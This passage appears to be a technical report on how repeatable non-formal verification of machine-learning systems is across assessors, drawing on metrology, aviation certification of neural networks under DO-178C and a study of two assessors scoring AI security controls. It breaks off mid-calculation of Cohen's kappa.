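# Non-formal verification of machine learning and its repeatability across assessors

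## What non-formal verification is, and what it means for it to be repeatable

Verification is checking whether a system meets its stated requirements. JCGM's *2.44 verification*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), defines it as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". An inspector who verifies a shop scale puts known weights on it and checks whether the readings fall within the permitted error. Engineers who verify software read the code, run it on test inputs, simulate it, or search systematically for ways it could cause harm. Sometimes they can prove that it has a property they care about.

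Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system has a precisely stated property. Non-formal verification is any verification that does not produce a proof, such as review, testing, simulation or hazard analysis. Most of the evidence that machine-learning systems are safe comes from non-formal methods.

An assessor applies the method and reports a result. The assessor may be a person, a team or an automated judge, such as a language model that grades answers. Two competent assessors can apply the same method to the same system and get different results, and a regulator who sees only one report cannot tell how much of the result depends on the system and how much on the assessor.

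### A proof and a test of the same network

Suppose a carmaker has a small neural network for detecting pedestrians. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using example pictures. This one takes a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, computes a score for "pedestrian" and a score for "no pedestrian", and returns the label with the higher score.

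Suppose the network correctly labels a picture, x, "pedestrian". A formal claim about x could be that every picture differing from it by at most 2 brightness steps at each pixel gets the same label. In symbols, f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 2 at each pixel i. Each of the 1,024 pixels can take up to five values, so the claim covers up to 5¹⁰²⁴ pictures, a number with 716 digits. That is too many to test one by one, so a proof has to reason about the whole set at once. If even one of these pictures gets a different label, it is a counterexample and refutes the claim.

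Non-formal claims about the same network rest on test results or human judgment. "It found the pedestrian in 990 of 1,000 test pictures" is a fact about those pictures, and it applies to others only to the extent that the test pictures resemble what the car will meet. "Three reviewers found the training data adequate for city driving by day" depends on what the reviewers mean by "adequate". According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on the use of formal methods, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis.

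### The families of method

The two bodies behind that standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), divide methods for assessing a neural network's robustness into statistical, formal and empirical ones. The division comes from ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), Part 1 of the series. Statistical methods compute a performance measure over a set of data, such as the share of pedestrians that the network misses. Formal methods use solvers, optimisation or abstract interpretation (calculation with ranges of values instead of single values) to prove that the output stays the same throughout a stated region of inputs. The empirical methods are field trials, testing after the fact and benchmarking. A field trial of the pedestrian network might use a car on a closed track with dummies stepping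 into its path.

Part 2 of the series, the standard on formal methods, came out in August 2023. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, which covers statistical methods, was still a draft in June 2026, though ISO had closed its members' vote on it. Assessors who wanted a common written procedure from the series then had a finished standard for proofs, which few of them produce, and only a draft for statistics on test data.

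Robustness is only one thing that an assessor may want to know, and three further methods matter for safety.

In a review, people read material such as a labelling guide, a data sheet or source code and judge it against criteria. Aircraft software rules treat analyses, but not reviews, as a source of repeatable evidence.

Hazard analysis is a structured search for ways in which a system could cause harm. Diemert and Weber (2023) list the usual techniques in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Failure modes and effects analysis works forwards from the ways in which each part can fail. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guide words such as "more" or "late" to each element of a design. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks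 for unsafe commands in a model of who controls what. An STPA analyst would ask what happens if the car's braking command comes too late, stops too soon or never comes.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021) survey methods that supply such evidence and note that the argument's structure must also be credible. Critics challenge a safety case with defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument or a piece of evidence. For example, all the test pictures might date from summer. A safety case draws on tests, reviews and hazard analyses, so any differences between assessors in those methods carry over to it. Assessors can also differ in how they weigh the argument.

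### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

Metrology has exact terms for the agreement between repeated results. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) defines precision as the closeness of agreement between values from replicate measurements, on the same or similar objects, under specified conditions. The type of precision depends on which conditions stay fixed. Under repeatability conditions, the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place all stay the same, and the measurements are made within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, the places, operators and measuring systems differ, and the different systems may follow different procedures. Intermediate precision lies between the two, with the same procedure and place over a longer period, while operators or instruments may change. JCGM also asks that a specification of reproducibility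 conditions list what changed and what did not, as far as is practical. It would be sensible to do the same in safety work, because a disagreement between two teams is hard to interpret if they also had different documents.

Hazard analysts use the words differently. Diemert and Weber use "repeatability" to mean whether different analysts get the same results when they apply the same method to the same system. A metrologist would call this reproducibility, or intermediate precision if the analysts work in one office and share their tools. To avoid confusion, this report uses the names in the last column below from here on.

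| What differs between two results | Metrology | Hazard analysis | Name from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the run: same assessor, same procedure | repeatability | no name in common use | repeatability across runs |
| The assessor: same system, method and evidence | reproducibility | repeatability | repeatability across assessors |

Metrologists usually express precision as a standard deviation or a similar measure, which requires numbers. Safety assessors often report categories ("adequate", "not adequate") or ranks (low, medium or high risk) instead. A draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), on which national bodies voted between April and July 2026, keeps ranks among the measurable quantities and adds a chapter on nominal properties, which have categories but no order. The chapter has entries for the uncertainty and comparability of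 such results but none for their repeatability. In practice, people compare categorical verdicts using raw agreement, the share of items on which two assessors give the same answer, or Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance.

Assessors can agree on a result that is wrong. Validity is the degree to which a result is right about what it claims to measure. JCGM has no entry for validity, but two of its concepts come close. Trueness is the closeness between the average of endlessly many repeated measurements and a reference value, and *2.45 validation* is verification against requirements that are adequate for an intended use. In JCGM, a systematic error stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, so repeating the measurement does not expose it. For example, ten assessors who all test the pedestrian network on the same daylight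 pictures may agree perfectly and all be wrong about its performance at night.

Disagreement gives some information about validity because it limits how accurate assessors can be. Suppose two assessors answer yes or no on a list of items, each with a correct answer, and their raw agreement is a. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy must be between (1 − a)/2 and (1 + a)/2. If they agree on 70 per cent of items, their average accuracy is between 15 and 85 per cent. High agreement alone proves little about validity, because two assessors who always agree could both be wrong every time.

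### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose an assessor checks whether the pedestrian network meets one requirement, that it shall detect pedestrians in front of the car. The assessor has to use judgement at seven points before reaching a verdict.

The assessor first decides where to draw the system boundary. It could contain the network alone, or also the camera, the code that shrinks the picture, and a tracker that combines ten frames before the car brakes. With the wider boundary, a miss in one frame may do no harm, but the assessment also covers faults in ordinary code. Khlaaf and Ryan give an example in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, their guidance from around 2020 for assessors of autonomous vehicles. They ran a static analysis tool, which examines code without executing it, on the source code of YOLO, a widely used object detector. The tool flagged memory leaks, unchecked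 memory operations that could leave the network with wrong but plausible weights, and a possible conflict over the buffer that holds live camera images. An assessor who examined only the trained network would not have reported any of these problems.

The intended conditions of use come next. ISO/IEC call the set of possible inputs the domain and require clearly defined attributes to describe it. Such a description involves many choices. In their face detector example, faces are at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70 per cent of the face visible, and performance falls off once the camera angle moves too far from straight on. The pedestrian requirement has no such list, so the assessor must decide whether it covers dusk, rain, wheelchair users, and people half hidden behind parked cars.

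The third choice is the property. The assessor has to turn "detect" into something measurable, which Ashmore and colleagues call requirement encoding. Candidates include the share of pedestrians missed, the false alarm rate, and the stability of the label when the picture changes slightly. Our assessor picks the share missed.

The assessor then needs data. Ashmore and colleagues want the verification set to be independent of the training set, and allow it to include items chosen deliberately to serve a verification aim. This leaves the assessor many choices about what to include. For example, the assessor might collect 1,000 pictures with a clearly visible pedestrian, and a colleague who reads the conditions of use more broadly might add 40 pictures of people more than half hidden.

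The procedure also leaves choices to the assessor, even though it sounds mechanical. The assessor can test single pictures or sequences, and can shrink the camera image in more than one way. A less obvious choice is which labels to recheck. If the assessor rechecks labels only where the network failed, some misses will turn out to be labelling mistakes and drop out of the count, while labelling mistakes that favoured the network will stay in. This lowers the miss rate without any change to the network.

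The sixth point is reading the result. Suppose the network misses 10 of the 1,000 pictures, a miss rate of 1.0 per cent. A 95 per cent confidence interval, which allows for chance in which pictures were sampled, runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. If 60 of the pictures show children and 6 of the 10 misses are among them, the miss rate for children is 10 per cent, and an assessor who never splits the data by age will not see it.

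Finally, suppose the acceptance threshold is a miss rate of 1.5 per cent. An assessor who compares the measured rate with the threshold passes the network. Another, who requires the upper end of the interval to be below the threshold, fails it on the same data. The colleague with the 40 extra pictures, 12 of which the network misses, counts 22 misses in 1,040, or 2.1 per cent, and also fails it. All three have calculated correctly, and the requirement provides no basis for choosing between their results. It also gives no reason for setting the threshold at 1.5 rather than 0.5 per cent.

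Small differences at each point add up. In a hypothetical case where two assessors make the same choice nine times out of ten at each of the seven points, and the points are independent, they would make the same choice at all seven in only 48 per cent of assessments (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). They would reach the same verdict more often than that, because many different choices lead to the same verdict.

Reviews and hazard analyses contain the same points in a different form. In a review, the data are the documents on the table, and the threshold is whatever the reviewer takes "adequate" to mean. In a hazard analysis, much of the judgement goes into drawing the system. Diemert and Weber observe that analysts' perspectives shape the control structure, STPA's model of who controls what, and that this model has a large effect on the outcome because every later step builds on it. The procedure in a hazard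 analysis also includes deciding when to stop. When Diemert and Weber applied STPA to three example systems, they recorded only one or two accident scenarios for each unsafe command because there were too many possible scenarios to write down. A second analyst could follow the method just as faithfully and record different ones. Finding out whether that happens often would take an experiment with several independent analysts, which they considered beyond the scope of their paper.

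### Does formal proof remove the problem?

Formal verification can prevent disagreement between assessors, but only in the last of its three steps. ISO/IEC describe these steps as defining a model of the system, stating the requirement mathematically, and applying a formal method, which yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Once the model and the requirement are written down, whether the model meets the requirement doesn't depend on who checks. Unlike with a review or field trial, two sound solvers that both reach a verdict cannot contradict each other, and anybody can rerun them.

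Assessors can get different results because solvers are sometimes inconclusive. Many networks consist of units that pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. If we fix whether each unit's input is positive, the whole network becomes a linear function, and a solver can use ordinary linear programming to check whether any permitted picture flips the label. But 50 units give up to 2⁵⁰ such combinations, about 10¹⁵, and practical networks have far more units. Good solvers rule out most combinations without checking each one, but not always before the time limit. An assessor whose solver runs out of time has no result, while another assessor with a faster computer or a better solver may have a proof. Abstract interpretation avoids checking these combinations by computing ranges of values through the network, but the ranges can grow so wide that the method cannot confirm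 a property that holds, so its outcome also depends on the tool.

The deployed program can also differ from the model in numerical precision. A proof usually treats the weights as exact real numbers, but the chip in the car rounds after every operation, and the rounded sum can depend on the order of addition. When the scores for "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" are almost tied, the deployed program can return a label that the proof rules out for the model. Many solvers also round, so two of them may disagree on a close case, which means at least one is unsound on that case.

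Better tools can reduce these technical limits, but an assessor still has to choose what to prove. In the pedestrian example, the 2 brightness steps were a judgement. If one assessor proves that no change of 2 steps flips the label and another finds a counterexample at 8 steps, both are right. Each result comes with its condition, so they can see at once why they differ, which is an advantage over two reviewers who both write "adequate". Somebody must still decide whether 2 steps or 8 steps is the change that matters on the road, and whether brightness is the right thing to vary at all. A rotated camera, for example, changes nearly every pixel by a lot, so a proof about small brightness changes does not cover it.

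ISO/IEC distinguish local from global robustness. A local property holds for inputs close to one sample picture, such as every rotation of a given car image within 5 degrees, and guarantees nothing about other pictures. A global property holds for all possible inputs. Assessors can state global properties when each input has a meaning, as in a system that keeps aircraft apart, where the inputs might be distances and speeds. Global properties are much harder to state when the inputs are pixels, because a single pixel value has no meaning by itself.

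Khlaaf and Ryan take the objection further, arguing that the neighbourhoods used in local proofs are arbitrary and that nobody can list in advance all the points around which the label ought to stay constant, because nobody can predict all future inputs. They find it unclear which safety claim a local robustness proof would support. This part of the objection does not depend on the tools, which have improved since they wrote. It may go a little too far, because a counterexample that a driver could plausibly meet is useful evidence whatever the neighbourhood. But they seem right that a set of local proofs should not be treated as a proof of safety.

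Judgements about data and threshold are still needed too. Suppose an assessor tries to prove the 2-step claim for each of the 1,000 test pictures, and the solver proves it for 900, refutes it for 60 and runs out of time on 40. Someone chose the pictures, and someone must now decide whether 900 is enough and how to count the 40.

Formal verification thus settles questions that are stated precisely, which makes it very useful for components with a precise specification. Khlaaf and Ryan consider Reluplex, an early solver for neural networks, promising for well-specified systems in which a network replaces conventional code. But engineers usually turn to machine learning where they have no such specification. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what makes an image show a pedestrian, and if someone could, an ordinary program would be enough. With conventional software, an assessor can compare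 the code with a document that describes what it should do in each case. Khlaaf and Ryan write that the designers of a learned component decide how it learns but not what it will learn. They add that the specifications of perception systems, such as cameras and laser scanners with the software that interprets them, are unbounded and not suited to provable constraints.

Data largely takes the place of the missing specification. Ashmore and colleagues describe machine learning as building components from incomplete training data, and the central question in their verification stage is whether the trained model performs well on inputs it has not seen. The answer depends on which unseen inputs the assessor chooses. The pictures and their labels define what counts as correct, so two assessors who collect different pictures hold the network to different standards, even when both start from the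 same written requirement. If the specification were complete, they could choose different test cases and still check the network against the same document.

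## Certifying a neural network under aircraft software rules

The aircraft industry's rule on which verification evidence is repeatable is in section 6.3 of DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. The American standards body RTCA published the standard in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues it as ED-12C. According to AdaCore's *A Fresh Take on DO-178C Software Reviews* (2024), analyses under section 6.3 "provide repeatable evidence of correctness", while reviews provide "a qualitative assessment of correctness".

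DO-178C grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would not affect safety. Developers have to meet more objectives at higher levels. RTCA wrote these objectives for code that people write and read, so anyone certifying a neural network has to work out what evidence could meet them.

### Reviews, analyses and tools that nobody checks

AdaCore, which sells verification tools, gives an example in which a function in ordinary code must set an output to active when a current is below 20 amperes for more than 10 milliseconds. If the program reads the current every 4 milliseconds and sets the output after three low readings in a row, the output can come too early, because three readings span only 8 milliseconds. One reviewer working through a checklist might reject the code, another might accept it because a 2-millisecond difference seems harmless,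 and a third might not notice the problem.

An analysis of the same code could check every path for variables that the program reads before assigning them a value. Two engineers who run the same analyser with the same settings on the same file will get the same list of variables.

AdaCore considers a typical project with requirements in ordinary language, one tool that checks coding rules and another that checks the code for inconsistencies. In such a project, engineers meet at least 29 of the 31 objectives for reviews and analyses by review. Aviation therefore relied heavily on qualitative judgement long before anyone proposed using neural networks in aircraft.

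DO-178C requires independence for some objectives, meaning that someone other than an item's developer must check it. Independence is required for 16 of the 31 objectives at Level A, 7 at Level B and none at Levels C and D. A tool can do the check instead of a second person. Independence helps because the author of an ambiguous sentence tends to read it as intended. But it produces only one outsider's verdict, and a second outsider might have reached a different one. A project can satisfy every independence requirement without anyone comparing two reviews of the same document.

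If an analyser silently skips some files, it gives every engineer the same clean result on every run, so repeating the analysis doesn't reveal the mistake. DO-178C therefore requires applicants to qualify any tool that replaces or shortens a required step if nobody checks its output. Qualifying a tool means showing that it works as intended for its particular use. The requirements are strictest for tools that could introduce an error into the flying software, such as code generators, and less strict for tools that could only miss one. A tool needs no qualification if engineers check its output, because their check should catch its mistakes.

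A training program sets a neural network's weights, and nobody can check those weights by reading them. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires applicants to qualify the training environment if they want credit for it. EASA prefers them to rely on that environment as little as possible and concentrate on the finished, frozen network. Certification therefore depends mostly on tests of that network.

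### A runway sign reader at Level D

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel worked through the Level D objectives for a small neural network. Their Runway Sign Classifier is a hypothetical product, but they built and tested the network. The network receives images from a camera on the front of a taxiing aircraft, draws a box around each airport sign and labels the sign as mandatory or informational. Ordinary text recognition software then extracts the words, and the system reads them out to the pilot. The pilot can still see the signs, so a failure would have only minor effects, which justifies Level D. The same network would need Level C if it could brake the aircraft, and Level B or A if it helped to steer an aircraft autonomously.

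The team generated 500 pictures of signs with a flight simulator and split them at random into 55 per cent for training, 15 per cent for tuning and 30 per cent for testing. They also added and hand-labelled about 50 frames from YouTube videos of taxiing aircraft. The network was required to detect more than 95 per cent of signs, and it detected over 99 per cent in the simulated and real test pictures combined.

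Dmitriev and colleagues list eleven development and verification objectives for Level D. Peer review supplied evidence for four, and testing supplied it for two. For two others, the requirements themselves were the only evidence needed. The team left the remaining three out of the study, mainly because ordinary methods would be enough for them. They describe their reviews as conventional and give no figure for how well the reviewers agreed.

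Whether a network can meet the Level D objectives depends on how an assessor classifies its weights. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) treats the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, a design detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. The idea comes from an example in DO-331, the DO-178C supplement on model-based development. Objectives for low-level requirements don't apply at Level D, so nobody has to show that the individual weights are accurate or traceable.

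But weights also resemble a parameter data file, such as a configuration table that changes what a program does without changing its code. Level D has an objective that requires the applicant to show that such a file is correct and complete, which involves verifying all the behaviour that results from it. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they exclude the objective. An assessor who treated the weights as a parameter data file could therefore fail a network that Dmitriev and colleagues would pass, even if they agreed on every test result.

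### What replaces the evidence for code

Reviewers of ordinary software check that the written requirements are accurate and consistent. They rely on judgement unless the team uses a formal notation, which a tool can check for contradictions. The sign reader's reviewers had to check both the written requirements and the training pictures, which count as requirements because they determine what the network learns.

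The written requirements were also open to interpretation. One states that the network shall work under normal lighting and with clear visibility. In the Level D study, pictures with poor visibility went into a robustness test, which the network could pass even if it missed a sign. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues kept the operating requirements unchanged for a Level C version and spelled them out as data requirements, which include rain, snow and fog. An assessor could treat fog as a normal condition, where a missed sign is a failure, or as an abnormal one, where it is acceptable. The same team's documents seem to allow both readings.

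Another objective is that the program complies with its requirements. Testers of ordinary code usually compare each output with the expected one, but testers of a network count successes, so the result depends on the formula they use. The system-level requirement for the sign reader is a "precision" of at least 95 per cent. Dmitriev and colleagues calculate this as correct detections divided by signs present, which most people in machine learning call recall. Precision normally means correct detections divided by all detections. Suppose a network finds 96 of the 100 signs in a test set but also draws 20 boxes where there is no sign. It passes with 96 per cent by their formula, but by the usual one it scores 96 out of 116, or 83 per cent, and fails.

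The separate robustness test does penalise false boxes, because it includes pictures without signs. But it also accepts missed signs in bad light, so a network that never reported anything would score 100 per cent on it, though it would fail the main test.

Once the formula is fixed, counting is repeatable, so a second assessor who ran the frozen network on the same pictures should get the same score. An assessor who collected new pictures might well get a lower one. The network initially did worse on the test pictures than on the tuning pictures, so the team examined the failures, corrected errors in the data, enlarged the dataset and retrained until the score was high enough. That is a sensible way to improve a network, but it makes the final score a less independent measure of how the network will do on an unfamiliar taxiway.

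Traceability is harder to replace. In ordinary code, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines that implement it and back again. This is impossible with weights, because no particular weight serves a particular requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues traced the data instead. In the Level D study, they sorted the test pictures into folders named after requirements. For Level C, they wrote a tool called DataTrace, which uses tags on the data files to produce a table linking pictures to data requirements. Anyone can regenerate the table, but it takes judgement to decide whether a picture tagged "dusk" really shows dusk. They reviewed a sample of the pictures to check this.

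The table also does not specify how much coverage is enough. The team wrote 20 data requirements: 3 airports, 4 kinds of weather, 4 times of day, 3 distances, 3 camera heights and 3 sideways offsets. If each requirement counts separately, four well-chosen pictures could cover all 20. But there are 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, and the 500 simulator pictures that the team reused from the Level D study for the Level C version could cover at most 39 per cent of them. Two assessors using the same table could reasonably disagree about whether the data were complete.

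Structural coverage is the clearest example of an analysis that stays repeatable but loses its value when applied to a neural network. For ordinary code, a tool records which statements and branches the tests have exercised. At Level A, it also checks that each condition within a decision has changed the outcome on its own. If no test reaches a piece of code, the code may do something nobody asked for, or the tests may be incomplete. A neural network performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every picture, and its behaviour depends on the numbers being multiplied and added. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input achieved 100 per cent code coverage. Every assessor would get this result but learn almost nothing about the network from it.

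Researchers have instead proposed measuring which artificial neurons a set of tests activates. Once "activated" is defined, this calculation is also repeatable. However, someone must choose the definition and decide how much neuron coverage a Level C system needs. Dmitriev and colleagues write that these metrics still need to be analyzed further and mapped to the levels.

For Level C, the team avoided some of these problems through the system's design. They ran two different networks in parallel, trained on pictures from different flight simulators and developed by different people. A monitor blocks the output if the networks disagree about a sign. Each network then needs to meet only Level D, while the pair meets Level C. Different people must also verify the two networks, but since they check different networks, this does not show whether two people would agree about the same one.

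The monitor divides the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the ratio is below 0.32, it treats the boxes as disagreeing and blocks the output. Dmitriev and colleagues chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, not by working out how large an error would be dangerous. A second assessor couldn't derive it from the published figures, which give the ratios a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54. A quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47, so this is probably a misprint.

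### Lists of evidence and arguments from properties

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the evidence a regulator would need. NASA researchers wrote it to inform the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The list covers operating conditions, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification. The paper defines evidence as a product of the development process, such as a dataset or a test log, together with a verifiable statement of fact about it. The statement can be qualitative or quantitative, so the definition does not favour repeatable evidence.

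Some items on the list are calculations, such as the share of a dataset that falls within the intended operating conditions, or a proof that small changes to one input leave the label unchanged. Others depend on judgement. For example, to show that data are representative, somebody has to decide which characteristics of the operating environment matter. Agogino and colleagues also note that measures of a model's performance are hard to relate to safety objectives. They deliberately leave open how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality, and two assessors with the same file would be most likely to differ on that question.

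The FAA has sponsored work on a more compact alternative, the Overarching Properties. Instead of meeting dozens of separate objectives, an applicant argues that a product has three properties. Intent means that the written description of the intended behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want from the product. Correctness means that the product behaves as described under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

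This suits machine learning in that an applicant doesn't have to pretend that weights are requirements or that code coverage is informative. But the assessor has to judge more. An argument that the sign reader is correct might rest on three premises: the network detected over 95 per cent of the signs in the test pictures, the program on the aircraft gives the same outputs as the tested network, and the test pictures represent the conditions in which the aircraft will taxi. Any assessor can check the first two by running the software. Their judgement of the third depends on what they know about airports and which differences between pictures they think are important. Assessors who accept all three can still disagree about whether they establish correctness, for example if one wants separate results for snow.

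Innocuity is even harder to show. In ordinary code, structural coverage helps engineers find parts that aren't needed to meet any requirement. Nobody can identify such parts in a neural network, so the applicant has to argue about the network's behaviour, perhaps by showing that a monitor stops unsuitable pictures from reaching it. Part of the argument then depends on the monitor, which can be ordinary code, but somebody still has to define what makes a picture unsuitable.

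### The standards in late 2026

Aviation has no finished standard for machine learning. A joint committee of EUROCAE's working group WG-114 and SAE International's G-34 has been writing one since 2019, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Use cases and supporting information are due in June 2027.

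The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards, and only up to Level C. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as performance against thresholds, which would give assessors a measurement to repeat once somebody has chosen the threshold. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that DO-178C, including its distinction between reviews and analyses, will continue to apply unchanged to the software that implements the network.

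EASA has published guidance while the committee works. In 2026 it opened a third issue of its concept paper on artificial intelligence for comment until 12 August. This issue adds reinforcement learning and applications in which the human user may not be present (EASA, 2026). EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into rules. It published its first proposal on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). In *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, Bailey (2025) reported that a second would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

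EASA's existing objectives would make some results easier to repeat. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe requirements for tests on independent data, quantifiable bounds on how well a network generalises, and records of how the applicant produced each version of the network. A second assessor could use such records to rerun many of the calculations. But none of the objectives Bezzecchi and colleagues describe requires anyone to check that two assessors reach the same result.

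The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. It has approved a method for showing compliance for a Level D network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. An assessor should be able to run that algorithm to get the expected answer for any input, which nobody can do for pictures of runway signs. The approval shows that existing rules can accommodate a neural network, but it is weak evidence that they can accommodate one that interprets images.

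Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA is concerned about the draft standard's emphasis on the development process. It would rather evaluate the deployed network, using characteristics such as expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input. The FAA's preference has an advantage for repeatability because another assessor can measure a finished network's error again on the same data, whereas records of the development process mostly show that people carried out the required steps.

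### What a review may support

One could fairly object that none of this is a problem, because DO-178C accepts reviews as well as analyses. A certification authority that approves conventional software with 29 of 31 objectives met by review can hardly reject a network merely because people reviewed its training data. Some questions can also be settled only by review. For example, people who know how aircraft taxi have to judge whether "clear visibility" is the right requirement for a sign reader, and an analysis would not settle this even if it gave everyone the same number.

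An analysis can support a claim about a fixed object, such as "this network detects 99 per cent of the signs in these pictures", while a review can support the claim that competent people looked at the pictures and found them adequate. Claiming that any competent reviewer would have found them adequate requires a comparison of several reviews. Applicants make a mistake when they present a review finding as if it were an analysis result, for example by reporting "data complete" next to a test score without stating who judged the data complete and by what criteria.

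This matters little at Level D, because the pilot can look out of the window. DO-178C requires more independence and analysis for more critical software, which makes the evidence more repeatable for ordinary code. For a neural network, the added analyses mostly fail. Structural coverage loses its meaning and nobody can trace the weights, so a higher level mainly adds questions that people have to settle by judgement. EASA's decision not to accept learned components at Levels A and B for now therefore seems reasonable.

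## Two assessors scoring the same AI security controls

None of the aviation projects above compared two assessors' results on the same system. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) made such a comparison for the security of AI software in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. They published every score from both assessors, so anyone can recalculate their statistics and see what the assessors disagreed about.

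Their framework rates how easily an attacker could carry out each of 54 attack techniques against an AI project, such as copying a model by querying it many times. The techniques come from ATLAS, the American organisation MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. An assessor first scores the project's controls, which are safeguards such as a limit on how many requests a user may send. Each control gets a score from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). A program then converts these scores into a feasibility level for each technique, from 0 (least feasible) to 3 (most feasible).

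### The rubric and the admissible evidence

The full framework has 62 controls, but many leave evidence only inside an organisation, such as records of incident drills. For their experiments, Huang and colleagues used 15 controls that an outsider can look for in a public code repository. A second assessor independently rescored these 15 for two of the projects, KServe and vLLM, which both run machine-learning models on servers. Both assessors scored the same frozen version of each project.

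The rubric describes each score in a few words. These are the entries for four of the controls, with the scores from assessors A and B:

| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | KServe (A, B) | vLLM (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | floating | partial | pinned, not verified | pinned and verified | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Vulnerability scanning | never | ad hoc | scheduled | scheduled, blocks merges | 0, 2 | 2, 1 |
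| Release hashes | none | hashes only | signed hashes | signed, with registry provenance | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Incident response | no plan | draft | trained | drilled and improved | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

Huang and colleagues also list the files that count as evidence for each control. For version pinning, which means fixing the exact versions of a project's outside components, these are the files in which programmers record those components. A control scores 0 if none of the listed files exists or if they don't show the safeguard. The assessors therefore had the same system, method and evidence, which made this a direct test of repeatability across assessors.

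The two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases, or 60.0 per cent. They were one level apart in 11 cases and two levels apart in one, so they agreed to within one level 96.7 per cent of the time. They matched on 11 of the 15 controls for vLLM but only 7 of the 15 for KServe. Neither was clearly stricter, since A gave the higher score five times and B seven times. Both gave vLLM a total of 12 points because their four disagreements cancelled out, so a manager who compared only the totals would have missed them.

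### What the assessors disagreed about

According to Huang and colleagues, the assessors disagreed mostly when a document described a safeguard but the repository had no dedicated file to confirm it.

The two assessors' scores differed by two levels only once, on vulnerability scanning for KServe. Vulnerability scanning is a pipeline control, a check that runs when programmers change the code. A project's security policy may say that the team scans for vulnerabilities even though nothing forces a scan before new code goes in. The list of admissible evidence for this control includes both the security policy and the scanners' configuration files, so an assessor who accepts a stated intention and one who looks for an enforced scan could both claim to be following the list.

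Release integrity controls let users check that nobody has altered a download. Developers can publish hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the released files, for this purpose. They may publish them outside the repository, and only for some releases. Assessor A gave both projects 1 for release hashes, and Assessor B gave both 0.

These two controls account for only four of the 12 disagreements. Another five concern governance, such as incident response and threat modelling, where Huang and colleagues mention similar ambiguity. The other three concern access control, request limits and abuse detection on KServe.

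The wording of the rubric probably contributed to the disagreement too. For incident response, a 1 means "draft" and a 2 means "trained", but the only admissible files are policy documents, which can hardly show whether anyone has had training. On both projects, one assessor gave a 1 and the other gave a 2. They agreed on version pinning, where the evidence is a list of version numbers, but they also agreed on whether each project could return to an earlier release, where the evidence is ordinary documentation. The type of file therefore does not fully explain where they disagreed.

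### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance by estimating how often the assessors would match if each kept their own mix of scores but assigned them to the controls at random.

A gave 13 zeros, 7 ones, 9 twos and 1 three. B gave 12, 7, 9 and 2. If they had assigned these scores at random, the probability of both giving a particular control 0 would be 13/30 × 12/30. Adding the same product for the other three scores gives an expected agreement of (156 + 49 + 81 + 2)/900, or 0.32. With observed agreement written as pₒ and expected agreement as pₑ, the formula is:

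κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.41

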